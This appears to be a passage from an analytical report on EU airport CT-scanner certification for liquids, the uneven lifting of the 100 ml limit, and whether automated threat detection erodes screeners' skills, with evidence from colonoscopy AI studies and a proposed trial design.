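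ACI Europe welcomed the approval but thought it came too late, halfway through the summer season and three months after Britain's. Its *Europe’s airports issue stark warning, calling for urgent EU leadership and action* (2025) argued that the EU relies on goodwill between governments and can't guarantee that they test in the same way. ACI Europe wants the Commission to run a single, properly funded system, aligned with those of Britain and the United States.

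A common test method would be a clear improvement. The case for faster testing is less clear, because the original problem was probably that a test missed something. More money could make testing both faster and more thorough, but if only one were possible, airports waiting to use expensive scanners would have a strong reason to prefer speed.

### Other manufacturers

When ECAC approved the Smiths Detection software, ACI Europe warned that other manufacturers had similar technology ready but did not know when it would be tested. A year later, ECAC's public list showed little progress. In the 6 July 2026 edition, 40 of the 41 entries that meet C3 carry an asterisk for the 100 ml limit. The exception is algorithm 20-71-00.

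ECAC added one of the 40, new software for the Leidos ClearScan HS, on 29 May 2026 and gave it an asterisk, although the footnote applies the limit only to equipment first listed before August 2024. The asterisk may be an error. If not, something other than the 2024 regulation must be restricting the scanner.

Algorithm 20-50-00 is also still listed as a C3 configuration, more than two years after the Commission found that it did not meet the requirements for liquids. A buyer has to notice the asterisk and read the footnote on the last page to learn of the limit.

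The list may understate how many scanners can handle large containers, because governments can approve equipment themselves and ECAC may have recognised other software since July. According to the public list, only one manufacturer's scanner had the fix two years after the Commission restricted them all.

### Liquid limits in late 2026

On 28 July 2025, three days after ECAC's decision, Milan's Linate and Malpensa airports announced that passengers could again carry liquids in containers of up to 2 litres, Travel Tomorrow reported. Other airports had to wait even if they owned the right scanners.

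*Europe's airports prepare to ease unpopular liquid rules* (Connor, 2025) reports that Frankfurt had CT scanners in 40 of its nearly 190 lanes. The airport could not tell passengers in advance which lane they would use, so it kept the old limit everywhere. Munich had many of the scanners but put off the software upgrade until after the summer to avoid disrupting the holiday season. The European Commission counted about 700 CT scanners in use or being introduced in 21 EU countries, and left each airport to decide whether and when to change its rules.

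More airports dropped the limit in 2026 as they finished converting their lanes. Zurich moved to 2 litres for local departing passengers on 26 June, after installing CT scanners in all 26 lanes (Adams (2026), in *Zurich Airport Raises Liquid Limit to 2 Litres from June 26*). Shannon ended the 100 ml limit on 7 September (Claffey (2026), in *Shannon Airport ends 100ml liquid limit for passenger hand luggage*). It had upgraded its C3 scanners from 2021 (Corry (2026), in *Shannon airport allows containers up to two litres*), so early buyers did not necessarily have to replace their machines. A week later, Munich was about to drop the limit at all its checkpoints, according to ntv's *An diesem Flughafen fällt die 100-Milliliter-Regel fürs Handgepäck ganz weg* (2026).

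In Britain, passengers can now leave liquids in their bags at every airport, but only some airports accept large containers. Heathrow, Edinburgh and Birmingham allow containers of up to 2 litres (Baker, *The UK's airport liquid rules for 2026*). Jersey Airport still had the 100 ml limit in August 2026, 20 years after its introduction, and had no specific plans to change it (Innes, 2026, *'Temporary' security restriction remains in force at Jersey Airport*). A bottle allowed through security on the way out may therefore be refused on the way home.

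### Why neither screeners nor everyday use revealed the fault

A screener looking at one of these images would have seen a bottle, but little to show whether the liquid inside was harmless. The fault was probably a missing alarm, in which case there was also no frame around the bottle to draw the screener's attention. Letting screeners judge explosives alarms on screen would then have made no difference, because there was no alarm to judge.

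The 100 ml limit worked as an emergency measure because passengers and officers can check a bottle's size by reading the label, whereas only the scanner could assess its contents.

Everyday use was also unlikely to reveal the fault. Attackers almost never bring liquid explosives to a checkpoint, and threat image projection tests the screener, not the detection software. Routine equipment tests are good at catching a scanner that has stopped working properly, but these scanners were probably working as they had when they passed certification.

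Even testing new software might have missed the weakness, because simulator re-tests reuse the recordings from an earlier full test. If those recordings contained too few large containers of explosive, every later version of the software could pass with the same weakness. To find such a gap, someone has to test approved equipment against threats that the first test left out. The evaluation process doesn't require this, because ECAC's results never expire.

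Testing, rather than an attack, appears to have exposed the fault. The Commission then restricted every affected scanner by law, and Smiths Detection corrected its scanner with a software update 15 months after the suspension. Changing how thousands of screeners judge alarms would be much harder than updating software.

### What a hidden fault costs under each arrangement

Suppose a laboratory puts a machine's hit rate at 80%, but the true rate for one type of threat is 30%. For liquid explosives, assume screeners who may overrule alarms accept 60% of the correct alarms and notice only 5% of the threats the machine misses. For guns, assume they accept every correct APIDS alarm and find half of the guns APIDS misses.

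| Threats sent to a search (illustrative) | If the certificate is right | With the hidden fault |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid explosive, on-screen resolution | 49% | 21.5% |
| Liquid explosive, automated decision with all images viewed | 81% | 33.5% |
| Liquid explosive, alarm-only viewing in Europe | 80% | 30% |
| Guns, all images viewed | 90% | 65% |
| Guns, alarm-only viewing | 80% | 30% |

If a scanner detects fewer explosives than its certificate states, detection falls by more percentage points under automated decisions than under on-screen resolution, because automated decisions act on every alarm. They still find more explosives, because a screener who dismisses correct alarms lowers detection further. The events of 2024 are therefore no reason to let screeners clear explosives alarms again.

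The case for alarm-only viewing weakens more, though mainly because of guns and knives. A screener who looks at every image adds only 3.5 percentage points to the detection of liquids, even when the machine is faulty, but adds 35 points for guns, because people can recognise a gun that the software has missed. The APIDS standards are as secret as the C3 standard was, so outsiders can't check whether the tests cover every type of weapon that matters.

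An airport that adopts alarm-only viewing also needs to be able to reverse the change. In 2024, airports had a month to return to the 100 ml limit, which mostly required signs, bins and some extra staff. If regulators found a similar fault in APIDS software, screeners might have to start viewing every image again. In the earlier example, they would view 300 images an hour instead of 41, about seven times as many. New screeners have to complete training and pass their tests before they can work, so an airport that had cut its staff could not hire enough screeners within a month.

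## Whether automated detection erodes screeners' own skill

If a fault in APIDS software forced an airport to give up alarm-only viewing after five years, the airport would have to find enough screeners, and some of its existing ones might be out of practice at searching unmarked images. Those hired during the five years might never have done it. The same lack of practice would matter whenever the software broke down or missed a knife in a bag that a screener did see.

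Other industries have worried about this for decades. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described how machines meant to improve a human ability can weaken it. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* gives the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its automatic flight system returned control to the crew. Investigators listed the crew's lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude among the causes. Airline guidelines now recommend that pilots regularly practise manual flying.

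### Three claims that need different studies

People who say automation "deskills" screeners may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| Claim | Study that would test it |
|---|---|
| Screeners search less well while the aid is on | The same screeners view similar images with and without the aid, and researchers compare how many of the threats the aid misses they find |
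| Skill fades over months of working with the aid | Screeners take a test without the aid before their airport adopts it and again afterwards, and so does a control group that never gets the aid |
| New staff never build the skill | Researchers randomly assign recruits to learn with or without the aid, then test all of them without it |

If screeners search less well only while the aid is on, switching it off solves the problem. If their skill has faded, they need retraining. Recruits who never learned to search unaided need to start almost from the beginning.

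Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) treat fading skill and failure to learn as separate problems in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development without performers' awareness?* The title suggests that people may not notice either one, so asking screeners to judge their own skill would be a poor test.

Failure to learn may be the most serious of the three for airports, because screeners leave often. About half of the screeners in the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues had been in the job for less than a year. Newcomers gain the most from automated help, so they have the most reason to rely on it. ECAC's *Training Task Force addresses emerging training challenges and sets 2026 priorities* (2026) reports that staff turnover and the need to maintain image recognition were both on the agenda.

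### What researchers have measured with screeners

No one seems to have published a study comparing how well screeners detect threats unaided before and after their airport adopts automated detection. CASRA's publication list includes work on training, night work and responses to alarms, but no study of this kind.

One experiment addresses the claim that screeners search less well while the aid is on. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) reports that researchers used eye tracking to compare how long screeners look at threats with and without APIDS. They were still analysing the data in June 2025. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether screeners' skill fades over months of using APIDS.

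The longest detailed record comes from the European airport whose threat image projection (TIP) data Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). Over four years, the screeners' average hit rate on projected threats rose to about 90%. But the scanners had no automated explosives detection, and the researchers left out data from several new systems the airport was trying. The record would make a good baseline for a study of deskilling, but it includes no data on screeners working with automated detection.

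Screeners of checked baggage in Europe are not ideal for such a study, even though they already see only images with an alarm. They look only for complete bombs, and simulator tests of their work put alarms on harmless images as well as on those with bombs. The tests therefore measure how well screeners judge alarms, and that skill could stay excellent while their ability to search an unmarked image declined.

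### Doctors who worked with detection software

The best-known evidence that skill fades comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, doctors move a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen, much as an EDSCB frames a suspicious object.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change to give doctors time to adjust to the software.

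| | Before, unaided | After, unaided | After, with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

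The study had no control group of doctors who never used the software, so something else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

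The last column of the table fits that explanation fairly well. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in slightly fewer patients than before it arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. If they had merely come to rely on the software, they should have done at least as well with it as they had before. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefit, because the doctors who worked without it in those trials had already become worse at working unaided.

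The fall was also very uneven. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the total drop. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. The women's rate started unusually high, so some of their decline may have been a return to a more normal rate. A general human tendency to over-rely on software would probably have caused a more even fall.

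Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors used to the software became less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. That would be a change of habit, which might reverse within weeks. In a published reply to letters about the study, three of the researchers describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

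By contrast, a longer study found no decline in unaided detection over three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single hospital from 2021 to 2023, with detection software in half of its examination rooms. It compared 2,356 patients examined with the software and 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who started with high detection rates maintained them without the software, and the other doctors' rates did not change significantly.

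Doctors in both studies did both aided and unaided examinations, so regular unaided practice can't explain why the results differ. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the same group's response to criticism of its study, reports no evidence of deskilling but warns that research on the question varies too much for definite conclusions. It also cites a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues, in which early training with detection software improved trainees' later colonoscopies. Learning with an aid may therefore help beginners, at least in medicine.

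Better evidence supports the claim that people search less well while an aid is on. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had the software. In another, people reading breast scans detected less when they expected the software to help.

The colonoscopy results apply only partly to airports. Doctors find adenomas in about a quarter of patients, whereas screeners almost never see a real bomb and learn mostly from training and projected images. Screeners whose scanner detects only explosives still search every image for guns and knives without help, hundreds of times a day. APIDS removes much of that practice, and with alarm-only viewing screeners never see unmarked images. The colonoscopy results are therefore more relevant to APIDS than to the explosives detection that most screeners have now.

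### Whether training keeps the skill alive

Airports already keep screeners in practice with TIP, regular image tests and recurrent training on a computer. There is good evidence that training works. Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger (2006), in *The role of recurrent CBT for increasing aviation security screeners’ visual knowledge*, tested 334 screeners before and after two years of training with software that adjusted the difficulty to each person. Their $d'$ rose by 85% on a test of whether they knew what prohibited items look like in an X-ray, and by 23% on a test that showed familiar guns and knives at awkward angles or under other objects for only four seconds.

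These screeners had averaged seven and a half years in the job before the first test, yet they evidently still had a lot to learn from the training. This lends some support to alarm-only viewing, because it suggests that screeners learn what rare threats look like mainly from training rather than from looking at passengers' bags. However, the study had no control group, and some of the gain may have come from taking the same tests twice.

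The difference between the two tests also suggests that screeners might first lose the ability to recognise unusual weapons, because it depends heavily on training. The ability to find an ordinary gun under a laptop seems to depend more on aptitude and may last longer. Unusual weapons are also the ones that APIDS software is most likely to miss.

Most of the 334 screeners trained at least twice a week for 20 minutes, or about 17 hours every half-year. The EU's 2015 rules require only six hours of image training and testing in the same period, so an airport that does the minimum shouldn't expect the same gains. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, also report better detection after a year of computer-based training. Both studies show that screeners improve while they train, but neither tested how long the skill lasts after training stops.

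Research described in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* suggests that screeners need to train on a wide variety of weapons, and may need continuing education to prepare them for new ones. Under alarm-only viewing, the weapons screeners see at work will mostly be ones the software can already find, so their training would have to concentrate on those it misses.

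TIP would need a bigger change. If the system projects threats only into flagged images, screeners never practise searching an unmarked one. If it adds unmarked images that all contain a threat, screeners will soon realise that every unmarked image is a test and contains a threat.

The system could mix the two kinds of unmarked image, with and without a threat. A screening position that covers four of the lanes in the earlier example would receive 164 flagged images an hour. The 5% sample of unflagged images suggested earlier would add another 52, and viewing them all would take about 54 minutes. If one in 20 of the added images contained a projected weapon, the screener would get two or three unaided tests an hour and reach 100 tests after about 40 hours at the screen. Buser and colleagues found that roughly 100 tests are needed to tell good screeners from poor ones, provided that the images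 aren't too easy.

The test images could follow the approach of some checked-baggage systems, which show complete, previously recorded images of bags instead of adding a threat to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Staff can remove unrealistic images beforehand and use images of harmless bags to measure how often screeners raise false alarms.

Doctors van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler remedy in a letter on *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the software off, and separate records of performance with and without it. They think practising a task less once a machine does it reliably isn't necessarily harmful, as long as institutions preserve the skills needed when the machine fails. A checkpoint could hide the APIDS frames until the screener has answered,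 so the screener would practise unaided and the software would still catch what the screener missed.

All of this reduces the savings from alarm-only viewing. Unaided practice takes up 13 of the 54 minutes in the four-lane example. An airport that bought the software to reduce staffing would be tempted to cut that practice first, especially because no one would notice any loss of skill until the software failed.

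### A study that would settle it

An airport group that plans to introduce APIDS in stages could run the study at little extra cost. It would choose at random which teams get the software first, and the teams still waiting would be the control group. Every screener would take a test without alarm frames before the change, and again after six, 12 and 24 months. The test would include unusual weapons and bare explosive, with different images each time. All teams would have the same amount of training, because differences in training could also affect the results.

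With 100 screeners in each group and 50 threat images per test, the study could measure the difference between the groups' changes in hit rate to within about three percentage points. A fall as large as the one in Poland would clearly exceed that margin. The estimate assumes a hit rate of about 75% and modest differences in how much individual screeners change. Differences between teams would widen the margin.

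At each stage, screeners who had the software would also view some images with it switched on, including threats it misses. Comparing their results on those threats with and without the software would show whether they search less well while it is on. New recruits would need to be randomly assigned separately, half to learn on lanes with APIDS and half on lanes without it. All would take the same unaided tests during their first two years.

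Finally, some of the experienced screeners would work without the software for a month and then take the test again. If they recovered within the month, the problem would be mostly habit, and regular shifts without the software should prevent it. If they didn't, an airport would have to retrain its screeners before it could safely switch the software off.
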